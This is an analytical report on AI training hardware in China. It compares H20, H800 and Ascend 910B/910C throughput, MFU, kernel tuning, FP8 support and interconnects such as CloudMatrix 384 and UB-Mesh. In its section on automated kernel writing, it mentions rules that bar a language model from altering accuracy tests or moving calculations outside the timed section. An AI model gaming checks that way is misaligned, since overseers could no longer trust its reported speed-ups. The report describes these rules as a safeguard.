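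The ratio also depends on the faster chip's utilization. Jin and colleagues trained a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on H800s at an MFU of 28% to 32%, or 276 to 321 TFLOP/s per chip. Matching each H800 would take 3.1 to 3.6 H20s at 60% MFU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data for safety, reports 558 TFLOP/s on each of 128 H100s, an MFU of 56%. Its model was dense, which suits a fast chip better, and matching each H100 would take 6.3 H20s. Four H20s per faster chip is a reasonable estimate for large mixture-of-experts models, the kind most leading Chinese developers now train, but the number could easily be three or six.

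Replacing DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s at this rate would take about 8,200 H20s. The H20 cluster would have 4.8 times as much memory and 4.8 times the total memory bandwidth. Engineers could use the extra memory to store intermediate values instead of recomputing them, or to split the model into fewer pipeline stages.

Power consumption would more than double. Specification sheets usually list the H800 at up to 700 watts and the H20 at 400, so the chips alone would draw up to 3.3 megawatts instead of 1.4. The cluster would also need about 1,000 servers instead of 256, with four times as many network connections and far more parts that can fail.

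Synchronization gets harder because a batch of a given size must be split across more chips. When Jin and colleagues split the same batch across 1,440 H800s instead of 240, speed rose 5.2 times rather than six, because each pipeline had less work and was idle for a larger share of the time. When they enlarged the batch in step with the number of chips, they lost almost no efficiency. But developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond a certain size each extra token improves the model less. That size grows during training, and MiniMax raised its batches in stages from 16 million tokens to 128 million. A very large H20 cluster would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage early in a run.

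Whether four slower chips are cheaper than one faster chip depends on the price list. In Ant's list, device D costs 4.9 times as much per hour as device E, so four of device E would do the same work for 18% less. StepFun estimates cloud prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20, so four H20s would cost 60% more than the H800 they replaced. Both lists date from 2025.

### Do H20 sales add to training capacity?

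Even if H20s are too slow for frontier pre-training, they can add to China's training capacity indirectly by taking over inference and the text generation in reinforcement learning, which frees faster chips to train. McGuire, who supports the controls, argues that any American chip adds capacity China badly needs, because Chinese companies make so few of their own. Those who think H20 sales do little for Chinese training point to the chip's low peak computing speed and consider it an inference chip.

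The H20 is fast enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. About 8,200 of them could do it in the same 54 days, and that is less than 1% of the H20s that Chinese customers bought. The chip's low speed is a bigger problem for larger runs. At the speeds above and with no time lost to failures, 100,000 H800s would finish a hypothetical run with 100 times DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic in under four months, while 100,000 H20s would need about 14 months. Matching the H800s' time would take about 385,000 H20s working together. Chinese customers have bought enough of them, but the chips are spread among many companies and data centres.

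Company practice gives some support to the indirect route. MiniMax trained its model on a cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 H800s and also tuned its inference software for the H20. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system for serving mixture-of-experts models that runs attention on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, which have less memory bandwidth. Ant's Ling team writes that fast chips are in heavy demand for serving users at peak hours, which leaves fewer for training. Moving that work to H20s would relieve the shortage, although Ant also ranked device E as the least available of its five types.

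How many H800s this frees depends on the model. By StepFun's figures, 100,000 H20s could replace roughly 100,000 H800s in generating text with Qwen3-235B at long contexts, but only about 17,000 with DeepSeek-V3. If the same H20s were used for training at an MFU of 60%, they would replace about 26,000 H800s. A developer with a model like DeepSeek-V3 might therefore gain more by training on H20s than by using them to free H800s, provided it could run a cluster that large.

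H20s can also free only a limited number of fast chips for training. Chinese customers legally bought only about 116,000 H800s, and some of those were already training models. Smuggled chips raise the limit, but 1.5 million H20s could probably take over all the inference running on fast chips in China, with many H20s left over. Any further H20s would add to training capacity only if developers used them in training runs, including to generate text for reinforcement learning.

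McGuire considers Beijing's reluctance to import H20s almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get Washington to approve better chips, rather than a sign that it thinks little of the H20. The H200, which Washington later approved, has more than six times the H20's processing power. If large training runs were the aim, holding out for the H200 made sense because a developer could build the same capacity with far fewer chips, even if the advantage in practice were closer to four times than six.

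## Ascend: how much of its peak speed training uses, and what the software contributes

The H20's rated speed is low, but developers can use most of it. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a much higher rated speed, about three-quarters of an H100's in 16-bit arithmetic, but engineers have to work hard to get even a third of it in training. Two detailed accounts by Chinese teams show how much depends on the software. One team raised its training speed per chip by 59% and the other nearly tripled it, both without changing the type of chip.

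### Inside an Ascend core

Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). Their cores combine a matrix unit called the Cube, a vector unit, a scalar unit and several data movers. The Cube multiplies matrices and provides nearly all of the chip's rated speed. The vector unit works on long rows of numbers, for example to add them, normalize them or convert them to another format. The scalar unit calculates memory addresses and controls the other parts.

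A matrix multiplication goes through these parts in stages. One data mover copies blocks of both matrices from the chip's main memory into an on-chip buffer. Another feeds small tiles from that buffer to the Cube, which multiplies two 16-by-16 tiles at a time (4,096 multiplications). An output stage then writes the finished block back to memory. All the stages run at once on different tiles, so the slowest one sets the pace. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), who describe their training work on Ascend in *SLAI T-Rex*, use this formula to tune the process:

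time ≈ the longest of (loading, feeding, multiplying, writing back, control)

Vector operations follow a shorter path. A mover loads the numbers into a buffer, the vector unit processes them, and another mover stores the result. These operations do little arithmetic per byte moved, so memory bandwidth usually limits their speed.

Programmers must plan more of this data movement on Ascend than on an Nvidia chip, which hides many delays by switching to other threads while some wait for data. On Ascend, the programmer chooses the tile sizes, decides what stays in the on-chip buffers and arranges for the next tile to arrive while the Cube is processing the current one. If all of this is done badly, a kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, can still give correct results, but it will leave the Cube idle most of the time.

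The shape of the model also matters. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team, recommends matrix dimensions in multiples of 256, so that the matrices still divide evenly into 16-by-16 tiles after engineers split them among chips.

### The software layers

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework developed largely around Nvidia's chips. The torch_npu plug-in passes PyTorch's operations to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. CANN includes compilers, a library of ready-made kernels and the runtime software that sends kernels to the chip. Developers write new kernels for it in the AscendC language. The communication library, HCCL, exchanges data between chips, for example to average gradients. MindSpeed, Huawei's training package, adapts Nvidia's Megatron software to Ascend and adds its own optimizations.

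A gap in any of these layers slows training. If no single kernel exists for an operation, PyTorch runs many small kernels instead, and each one reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. The host CPU, the ordinary processor in the same server, has to send each kernel to the chip, and if it falls behind, the chip sits idle.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's own large training run is the best evidence of what the Ascend 910B can do. The Pangu Team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 NPUs. The team reports test scores close to those of DeepSeek-R1, which has a similar size and design.

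The team first simulated around 10,000 model designs on the 910B to find one that suited the chip, taking account of computation, memory access and communication. It chose a design with 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. Wide layers suit the 910B because they involve more arithmetic per byte moved, and the chip has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and network bandwidth. In the simulation, the chosen design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers, though about half of that gain came from having fewer layers to compute. The simulator slightly underestimated training time, predicting 15.5 seconds for a step that took 17.2 on the real cluster.

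The first set-up reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 NPUs and processed 0.61 million tokens per second. The final one reached 30.0% on about 6,000 NPUs, at 1.46 million tokens per second. The Pangu Team attributes the gain to four changes. The last column below applies the team's percentages to the 18.9% starting point.

| Change, each added to those above | Total gain over the baseline | Implied MFU |
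|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Keeping the host CPU ahead of the chip | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Fused kernels | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The memory savings came from recomputing only selected values in the backward pass, instead of whole layers. The team recomputed values that required little computation and moved some of the others to the host server's memory until the chip needed them again.

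The team overlapped communication with computation on another small batch, as DeepSeek did with DualPipe, and reports hiding 95% of the communication this way. DualPipe doubles the memory needed for the model's parameters, so the team built its version on a different pipeline schedule, which gives each chip two separate groups of layers. That schedule also cut the chips' idle time in the pipeline from 19% to 10.5%.

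Work on the host CPU brought the largest single improvement, about a third of the total. In a mixture-of-experts model, the CPU must read from the chip how many tokens are going to each expert before it can set up their exchange, and meanwhile the chip runs out of work. These delays occur at different times on different servers, and because all the chips have to synchronize, each delay holds up the entire cluster. The team removed some of the synchronization points and tied processes to particular CPU cores. It also had the CPU send a long matrix multiplication first, so that the CPU could catch up while the chip was busy. None of this involves the Ascend chip's own speed, and the same problem exists on Nvidia systems.

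The last gain came from fused kernels, which combine several operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. The new kernels sort tokens by expert, put them back in order, and add up the experts' gradients.

Uneven use of the experts also slows training, because the chips with popular experts finish late. The team moved experts between chips according to recent demand and credits this with a 10% relative improvement in MFU, though the breakdown above doesn't list it separately. Dropping the excess tokens would have been simpler, but at the limit the team tested, this discarded about 8% of tokens in the 718-billion-parameter model and noticeably raised the training error in a smaller one.

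### Checking the 30% figure

The formula from the first section gives a much lower speed than an MFU of 30% suggests:

6 × 39 billion active parameters × 1.46 million tokens per second ÷ 6,000 NPUs ≈ 57 TFLOP/s

This is only 17% of the 910B's estimated peak of 330 TFLOP/s. Part of the difference probably comes from attention, which this formula leaves out. The model has the same number of layers and attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. If its training sequences were 8,192 tokens long, as in a smaller test by the same team, counting the full attention grid would add about 120 billion operations per token and raise the speed to about 86 TFLOP/s, or 26% of peak. Huawei's team may also have used a lower peak rating than 330, which is an estimate derived from ChinaTalk's conversion factors, and this may account for the rest.

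Comparing tokens processed per day avoids having to settle each chip's peak speed. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed about 273 billion tokens a day when training V3, while Huawei's cluster processed about 126 billion with almost three times as many chips. After adjusting for the small difference in active parameters, one H800 did the work of about six 910Bs, or about five if both models' compute counts include the full attention grid, compared with the three implied by the chips' rated 16-bit speeds.

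So in this run the 910B delivered 50% to 60% of what its H100-equivalent rating would suggest, with DeepSeek's H800 run as the baseline. Some of the shortfall is because DeepSeek used FP8, which the 910B lacks.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C

In July 2026, Li and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reported raising MFU on the 910C from 11.67% to 34.22%, a factor of 2.93, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The 11.67% baseline used a publicly available recipe.

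In this post-training run, the institute trained DeepSeek's finished model further on texts and worked examples from operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and routing. Because the run updated all of the model's parameters, each step had the same forward pass, backward pass and update as a pre-training step. The MFU is therefore relevant to pre-training too, although a long pre-training run on thousands of chips brings difficulties that a shorter one avoids. The MFU is less relevant to reinforcement learning, where the chips also spend much of their time generating text.

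The speed implied by the MFU depends on what the institute counted as one NPU. A 910C has two dies in one package and 128 GB of memory. Li and colleagues describe each NPU as having 64 GB and put 16 of them in a server, so they evidently counted each die separately. Each die's peak is about 380 TFLOP/s, half the chip's 760, so an MFU of 34.22% means about 130 TFLOP/s per die, or 260 per chip. If the institute had instead divided one die's work by the whole chip's peak, each die would have had to run at 68% of its own peak, which is hard to believe for a model of this kind.

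Memory was a constant problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 26 terabytes in training, which fills the entire memory of 400 dies before counting any intermediate values.

### Where the time went

Before optimizing, Li and colleagues recorded what the chips were doing during a training step. Communication took up 52.2% of the time that kernels were running:

| Activity | Share of kernel time |
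|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |
| Computation | 47.8% |

These shares include time spent waiting for data as well as time spent transferring it. A chip that is ready to receive data from the previous pipeline stage counts as communicating even if that stage hasn't finished its work, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the pipeline share to such stalls. Faster links would not have removed these stalls. Expert traffic, which DeepSeek struggled with on its H800s, was a small part of the total here because the dies shared the fast links of a Huawei SuperPoD.

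The Cube was also idle for much of the computation time. Matrix multiplication and similar operations made up only a third of that time. The kernel that took the most time was the backward pass of sparse attention, at about 17%. In sparse attention, each token uses only selected parts of the earlier text. This saves arithmetic, but the chip has to collect those parts from scattered places in memory. While this kernel ran, the Cube was multiplying only about 10% of the time, compared with 87% in the kernel for the experts' matrices and 53% in the one for ordinary matrices. A related kernel, for the component that selects the text, kept the scalar unit busy 96% of the time, mostly calculating addresses.

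The remaining time went largely to small operations that move data and do little arithmetic. The chip ran more than 200,000 computing kernels per step. Over 40,000 of them only converted numbers between formats, which took 6% of the computation time. On average, the vector kernels spent about 15% of their time computing, while the data movers that loaded their inputs were busy 68% of the time.

These figures roughly account for the low starting MFU. Computing took 47.8% of the time, and matrix work took a third of that, or 16% of the total. The Cube was busy for an average of about 70% of the matrix time, which gives 11%, close to the measured MFU of 11.67%.

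### How the institute tripled its speed

Li and colleagues describe three stages of work: parallelism, coordination between the NPU and the CPU, and kernels.

The changes to parallelism mainly reduced communication between chips. The attention layers had been split four ways to fit into memory. The institute split them only two ways and kept each expert whole. Like Huawei's Pangu Team, it chose a pipeline schedule that gives each chip several separate groups of layers. It rejected DualPipe because the chips were already using 52 to 55 GB of their 64 GB of memory and the expert traffic that DualPipe hides was only 14.5% of communication.

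Other changes kept the chips working during waits. One part of each layer, the shared expert, processes every token regardless of the router's choices, so the institute ran it while the chip waited for the number of tokens to send to the other experts. The institute also moved the running averages needed for parameter updates into the host server's memory. The chip fetches them in blocks, updating one block while the next is being transferred.

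The kernel work removed many of the small operations. The table gives times per training step, and the names refer to parts of the model's layers.

| Operation | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections, input side, forward | 1.29 | 0.43 | 3.0× |
| Hyper-connections, input side, backward | 1.91 | 1.02 | 1.9× |
| Hyper-connections, output side, forward | 1.71 | 0.62 | 2.7× |
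| Expert activation function, forward | 1.48 | 0.17 | 8.9× |
| Expert activation function, backward | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.3× |
| Position encoding, forward | 1.42 | 0.61 | 2.3× |
| Position encoding, backward | 1.60 | 0.45 | 3.5× |

Hyper-connections are the paths that carry data around each layer. Part of their overhead came from a single conversion in the Python code. It turned 16-bit numbers into 32-bit ones at the start of a chain of operations, which doubled the memory traffic for the rest of the chain. Li and colleagues removed the conversion and kept 32-bit precision only inside the kernels that needed it.

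The seven operations together took 10.2 seconds before the work and 3.5 seconds after it. Faster attention kernels saved roughly another 1.5 seconds, so the kernel improvements removed about 8 of the 40 seconds that the chips spent computing in each step. Even if each step had consisted only of computing, this would have made training only about 1.26 times as fast. The rest of the gain, a factor of about 2.3, must have come largely from parallelism and coordination with the CPU. This estimate is rough because the institute may also have improved kernels that aren't in these lists.

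A developer who followed the public recipe without doing this work would have got about 89 TFLOP/s from each 910C.

### How mature the kernels are

The slow kernels in this baseline mostly gave correct results, so the problem was more a lack of tuning for this model than missing functions on Ascend. The tuning was also uneven. A backward pass usually needs two to three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, but the sparse-attention backward kernel took 6 to 37 times as long as the forward kernel (24 to 33 milliseconds per call, against 0.9 to 4.2). Inference uses only the forward pass, so a chip can serve a new model efficiently long before it can train that model efficiently.

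*How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape*, a trade publication article from Architects' Tech Alliance, reports that DeepSeek announced full support for Huawei's Ascend 950PR on April 24, 2026. On Nvidia's chips, SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, could run V4-Pro from its release, and SemiAnalysis found that most of the advertised set-ups worked without major problems. Both reports concern inference, so neither shows how well Ascend chips train models. The Shenzhen training results three months later started from an MFU below 12%.

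Code written for GPUs can also run correctly but slowly on Ascend. Triton, a popular open-source language for writing kernels, has a version for Ascend. Li and colleagues compared a Triton kernel for normalization with a replacement written in AscendC. The Triton version divided the work into 4,096 small blocks, as is common on a GPU. The AscendC version used 48 larger blocks, kept more data on the chip and was 7.5 times as fast. Developers moving from Nvidia have to rewrite each such kernel, whereas CUDA users have often already written and shared fast versions for Nvidia's chips.

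Fragmentation also happens on Nvidia's chips, where PyTorch breaks unusual operations into small kernels, and Nvidia's engineers write fused kernels for the same reason. V4's attention and hyper-connections were new designs, so any chip would have needed some new kernels. Ascend and Nvidia differ in how many people can write these kernels and how much existing code they can start from.

### Automated kernel writing

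AI systems may reduce this labor shortage. Li and colleagues built AuraKernel, a tool that uses a language model to rewrite Ascend kernels. It starts from a working kernel, and an optimizer uses the timing formula above to pick promising tile sizes. This step alone cut the time for common matrix multiplications by 6.55%. The language model then proposes a code change, and the tool compiles it, checks its results and times it on a real NPU. The tool keeps a new version only if it is at least 2% faster. When a series of attempts fails, it goes back to the last good version and tries something else.

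To guard against false gains, the rules also bar the language model from altering the accuracy test or moving calculations outside the timed section.

In one campaign, AuraKernel improved 14 kernels written in Triton, making them 2.06 times as fast on average. The largest speed-up, 11.9 times, was for a normalization kernel that had left the vector unit waiting on the scalar unit. The harder sparse-attention kernels gained much less, 9% to 24%. AuraKernel found that neighboring tokens select almost exactly the same pieces of earlier text, but the old kernel fetched them again for every token. The new version handles several tokens together and fetches the pieces once.

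These results suggest that automation can quickly fix kernels that were badly suited to the chip. It helps much less when a kernel already runs close to the memory's speed limit, and Li and colleagues saw gains of only a few percent in those cases. Better kernels alone would not have solved the institute's main problem, which was time lost to communication and waiting. Language models also have less code to draw on for Ascend than for CUDA, because far less of it is public. This gap should shrink as teams release their kernels, which the institute says it plans to do.

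### Dense models and MFU

Dense models usually reach a higher MFU than mixture-of-experts models, on Ascend as on other chips, because they spend more of each step on large matrix multiplications. Nvidia measured this on its own chips. Ascend's Cube unit handles these multiplications well but does badly on the sorting, copying and address calculations that routing and sparse attention require.

A dense model also avoids several of the delays that the two teams had to work around. It doesn't exchange tokens between experts, no chip holds an overloaded expert, and the CPU doesn't have to check how many tokens are going where. Huawei had already written fused kernels for attention and normalization for an earlier dense Pangu model. Pangu Ultra MoE needed three more, plus the new communication schedule and the system for moving experts.

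A high MFU for a dense model on Ascend is therefore believable, but it is a poor guide to how the chip would perform on mixture-of-experts models.

### Comparing chips by delivered speed

A chip with a higher MFU isn't necessarily faster, so the table below also gives delivered speeds. It compares the Ascend results with runs from earlier sections and one on Nvidia's much newer GB300. The speed for Pangu Ultra MoE is the one calculated without attention, and the speeds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assume a peak of 760 TFLOP/s per chip.

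| Model | Chip | MFU | Peak used | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | H20-3e | 31% | BF16 | 46 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 17% | BF16 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, public recipe | Ascend 910C | 12% | BF16 | 89 |
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | H200 | 9% | BF16 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimized | Ascend 910C | 34% | BF16 | 260 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 35% | BF16 | 342 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | about 33% | FP8 | 1,648 |

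The optimized 910C and the GB300 have almost the same MFU, but the GB300 does more than six times as much work per second because its peak speed is much higher, at about 5,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP8.

Each optimized 910C delivered 76% of the training speed of one of DeepSeek's H800s, almost exactly what the two chips' rated 16-bit speeds would suggest. This is better than the 60% of an H100's performance that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found. Matching DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 2,700 910Cs at this speed, or about 7,900 with the public recipe.

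The 76% is probably too favorable to the 910C. DeepSeek's figure covers weeks of pre-training, while the institute's comes from a much smaller project, whose longest documented stability test used 64 chips (128 dies) and the smaller model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The institute may also count more operations as useful in its MFU than the simple formula does. For Pangu Ultra MoE, using the simple formula lowered the reported 30% to 17%. A similar reduction would leave the 910C at about 150 TFLOP/s, or 44% of the H800's speed, though the reduction would probably be smaller here because V4's sparse attention does less arithmetic. The evidence suggests that a 910C delivers between half and three-quarters of an H800's speed on a large mixture-of-experts model with excellent software, and a quarter or less with untuned software.

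### What FP8 changes

The 910B and 910C can't multiply numbers in FP8 because their Cubes lack the necessary circuits, which software can't add. Developers can still store numbers in 8 bits to save memory, but the chip has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. This is most likely because the design is old. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, about three years before Nvidia released the H100, its first data-centre chip with FP8, and the later 910 chips build on the same core architecture. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, also lacks FP8.

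The 950 series adds FP8, but its peak is higher than the 910C's only for developers who can train in that format. That requires writing FP8 kernels for Ascend, like the ones DeepSeek wrote for its H800s.

Moving matrix operations from a 910C, rated at 760 TFLOP/s, to a 950 running in FP8, rated at 1,000, would shorten them by 24%. Because those operations took a third of the computation time in the Shenzhen institute's baseline, the total would fall by only 8%.

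The other two-thirds depends largely on memory bandwidth. The 950DT's memory is 25% faster than the 910C's, while the 950PR's is half as fast as the 910C's. If all of the remaining work scaled with memory bandwidth, computation would take about 21% less time on a 950DT than on a 910C, but about 59% more on a 950PR. These figures are rough, since scalar work limits some of the attention kernels and FP8 would reduce some of the memory traffic. Even so, the 950PR, the only one of the two 950 chips in mass production for most of 2026, would probably be a poor replacement for the 910C in training models like V4.

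Architects' Tech Alliance reports that the 950PR runs DeepSeek-V4 inference up to 2.87 times as fast as an H20. The 950PR has 3.4 times the H20's FP8 peak but only 40% of its memory bandwidth, so a lead that large can only come from work limited by arithmetic speed, such as reading long prompts. It would probably be slower than an H20 at work limited by memory bandwidth.

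## How chips are connected, and how large a cluster can usefully grow

Developers with slower chips need more of them. Matching DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 8,200 H20s, or 2,700 to 7,900 Ascend 910Cs depending on the software. These estimates don't account for the effect of cluster size. A chip usually does less work in a larger cluster, because it gets a smaller share of each training step and has more chips to wait for.

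### What grows with the number of chips

Adding chips increases the total data sent in the gradient exchange but hardly changes how much each chip sends. In a common method, the copies of the model pass partial sums around a ring, and each chip sends about twice the size of its gradients, regardless of the number of copies. Replacing each fast chip with four slow ones therefore leaves the exchange time about the same. But the network carries four times as much data, and one bad link delays four times as many chips.

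If engineers spread the experts over more chips to share the work, more of each token's data has to cross the slower network between servers.

Idle time in the pipeline can grow faster than either. Under a simple schedule, the share of time lost at the start and end of each step is:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (sequences per pipeline + stages − 1)

DeepSeek's speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day and its step time of 19.9 seconds imply a batch of about 63 million tokens, or 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Suppose a developer keeps that batch, uses 16 pipeline stages with one chip each, and adds more chips of the same kind:

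| Chips | Pipelines | Sequences per pipeline | Idle share | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 128 | 120 | 11% | 1 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 30 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 24,576 | 1,536 | 10 | 60% | 5.4 |

Using twelve times as many chips trains the model only 5.4 times as fast. Better pipeline schedules, like the one Huawei used for Pangu Ultra MoE, waste less time, but they also become less efficient as each pipeline gets less work. A larger batch would give every pipeline more sequences, so how large a cluster can usefully grow depends partly on how large the batch can get.

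### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of how to change the parameters. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, which lets the developer take bigger steps and fewer of them. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, more text per step helps very little. The critical batch size is roughly where this happens. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed an approximate formula for the trade-off:

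steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

| Batch, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |

If the number of chips grows in step with the batch, each step takes about the same time, so the second column also shows how long the run takes. Raising the batch from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size takes four times as many chips and makes the run 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the chips from there shortens the run by only a quarter and raises the total arithmetic by half. The developer has to measure the critical size for each model.

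The largest batch MiniMax used, 128 million tokens, contains about 31,000 sequences. On 100,000 chips with the same 16-stage pipelines, each pipeline would get five sequences per step and the chips would be idle 75% of the time. If ten chips shared the work of each stage, each pipeline would get 50 sequences and the idle share would fall to 23%.

Chips that share a stage usually use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across them and only works well over fast links. The fastest links join chips into groups called scale-up domains, and a slower network connects the domains. A larger domain lets a developer put more chips on the same batch, which matters most to developers whose chips are weak. Splitting layers too finely leaves chips partly idle, because the matrices become too small to use them fully.

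The useful size of a cluster also depends on the model. A cluster of 100,000 910Cs running at the chip's best reported speed would finish a run like DeepSeek-V3's in about a day and a half. A cluster that size makes sense only for much larger models, which need more arithmetic per token, so each chip has more to do in every step.

### CloudMatrix 384

An H800 server has a scale-up domain of eight chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has one of 384 910Cs, each of which can send about 0.4 TB/s to the others. CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Huawei launched in March 2025.

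*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's paper on the system, describes 48 servers with eight 910Cs and seven switch chips each. Each switch chip links to 16 second-level switch chips, which have 48 ports each, one per server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so the network is non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. Four of the system's 16 racks hold only switches. All 48 ports on each second-level chip are in use, so a bigger system of this kind would need larger switches or a third level of them.

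DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on four servers because, with eight, the traffic could have taken about 490 microseconds per token on its H800s. The same traffic would take about 83 microseconds on CloudMatrix if the links reach 80% of their rated speed and all data travels in 16-bit format. The arithmetic would take about 850 microseconds at the 910C's best reported speed, so DeepSeek's restriction would be unnecessary. Eight-way tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided, would lengthen the work by a little under a fifth, compared with nearly half on the H800.

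Huawei's published results for CloudMatrix cover only inference. The team served DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies and generated 1,943 tokens per second per 910C, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for its H800s, though the two set-ups differ. The Shenzhen institute's work gives some encouraging evidence about training, since expert traffic took only 7.6% of the time, but other communication and waiting took far more.

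Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's rotating chairmen. A year later, Huawei said the number had passed 1,000, as TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand systems contain up to 384,000 chips, but they belong to many customers, and data moves more slowly between systems than within them.

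Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack at 0.9 TB/s per chip, and its network is also non-blocking. With GB300 chips, the rack has about 60% of the 16-bit computing power of a whole CloudMatrix. Bandwidth drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip for traffic that leaves the rack, according to Epoch AI, so developers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it. Chinese companies can't legally import these racks, and the Nvidia systems they were able to buy mostly have eight-chip domains.

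| System | Chips in the domain | Link per chip, one way | 16-bit operations per byte sent, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 0.2 TB/s | 4,900 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | about 2,800 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | 1,900 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | about 500 |

A low figure in the last column means the link is fast relative to the chip's arithmetic. By this measure the Ascend systems look better than Nvidia's, partly because their chips are slower. But the Atlas 950's 1.0 TB/s is a different kind of figure from the others.

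### UB-Mesh and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, Epoch AI writes, so the Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses a hierarchy. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, describe the design:

- A board holds eight chips, and each has a direct cable to the other seven.
- A rack holds eight boards. Each chip also has a direct cable to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards, so any two of the rack's 64 chips are at most two hops apart.
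- A pod is a grid of four by four racks, or 1,024 chips. Each rack has direct links to the other three in its row and the other three in its column.
- Large switches join eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

The design relies on most training traffic being local. In Liao and colleagues' analysis of a Huawei mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, tensor parallelism produced 53% of the traffic and sequence parallelism, which splits long texts among chips, produced another 44%. Both can usually stay within a small group of neighboring chips. Expert parallelism produced 1.5%, data parallelism 1.3% and pipeline parallelism 0.1%. Fast links between distant chips would therefore be largely wasted. Compared with a non-blocking network, the design needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, and in Huawei's simulations models trained at most 7% more slowly.

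That 7% may be too low for the models Chinese developers now train. The mixture-of-experts models in the simulation had 16 and 32 experts per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256. DeepSeek also trained without tensor parallelism, so a much larger share of its traffic went to experts, often on distant chips. A hierarchy handles this kind of traffic worst.

### Injected and guaranteed bandwidth

Injection bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. In a non-blocking network, data reaches a distant chip at that same rate even when thousands of other chips are sending, but in a hierarchy, chips share the links at the upper levels, so data can arrive more slowly.

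In the published UB-Mesh design, chips have less bandwidth to other racks than within their own. Each chip has 72 lanes, the individual channels that make up its links. A rack of 64 chips has 1,024 lanes to the outside, or 16 per chip, so if every chip sent data to other racks at once, each could send at 22% of its full rate. Direct links to six other racks use 768 of those 1,024 lanes, which appears to leave four lanes per chip, or about 6% of the full rate, for traffic to other pods. Inside the rack, each chip's remaining 56 lanes serve 14 neighbors. If they are split evenly, each pair of neighbors has four direct lanes, although the routing software can send more data between them through other chips.

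If the Atlas 950 kept these proportions, a chip rated at 1 TB/s would have about 0.22 TB/s to other racks and 0.06 TB/s to other pods when all chips were sending. Nvidia's chip would have four times as much within its group of 72, and somewhat more outside it than the Ascend chip has between pods. But Huawei may have changed the proportions. Liao and colleagues connect racks mainly with electrical cables, whereas Xu describes optical links between all Atlas 950 cabinets.

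Knowing the bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that one half of a system can send to the other half, would settle this. For the NVL72, it is as high as the combined rate at which the chips can send data into the network. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published this figure for its SuperPoDs, or the bandwidth between pairs of chips. The 16 PB/s total that Huawei publishes for the Atlas 950 is just 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 TB/s, counting both directions. Xu said that this was 62 times the bandwidth of an upcoming Nvidia system, but that compares what Huawei's chips can send into the network with what Nvidia's network can deliver.

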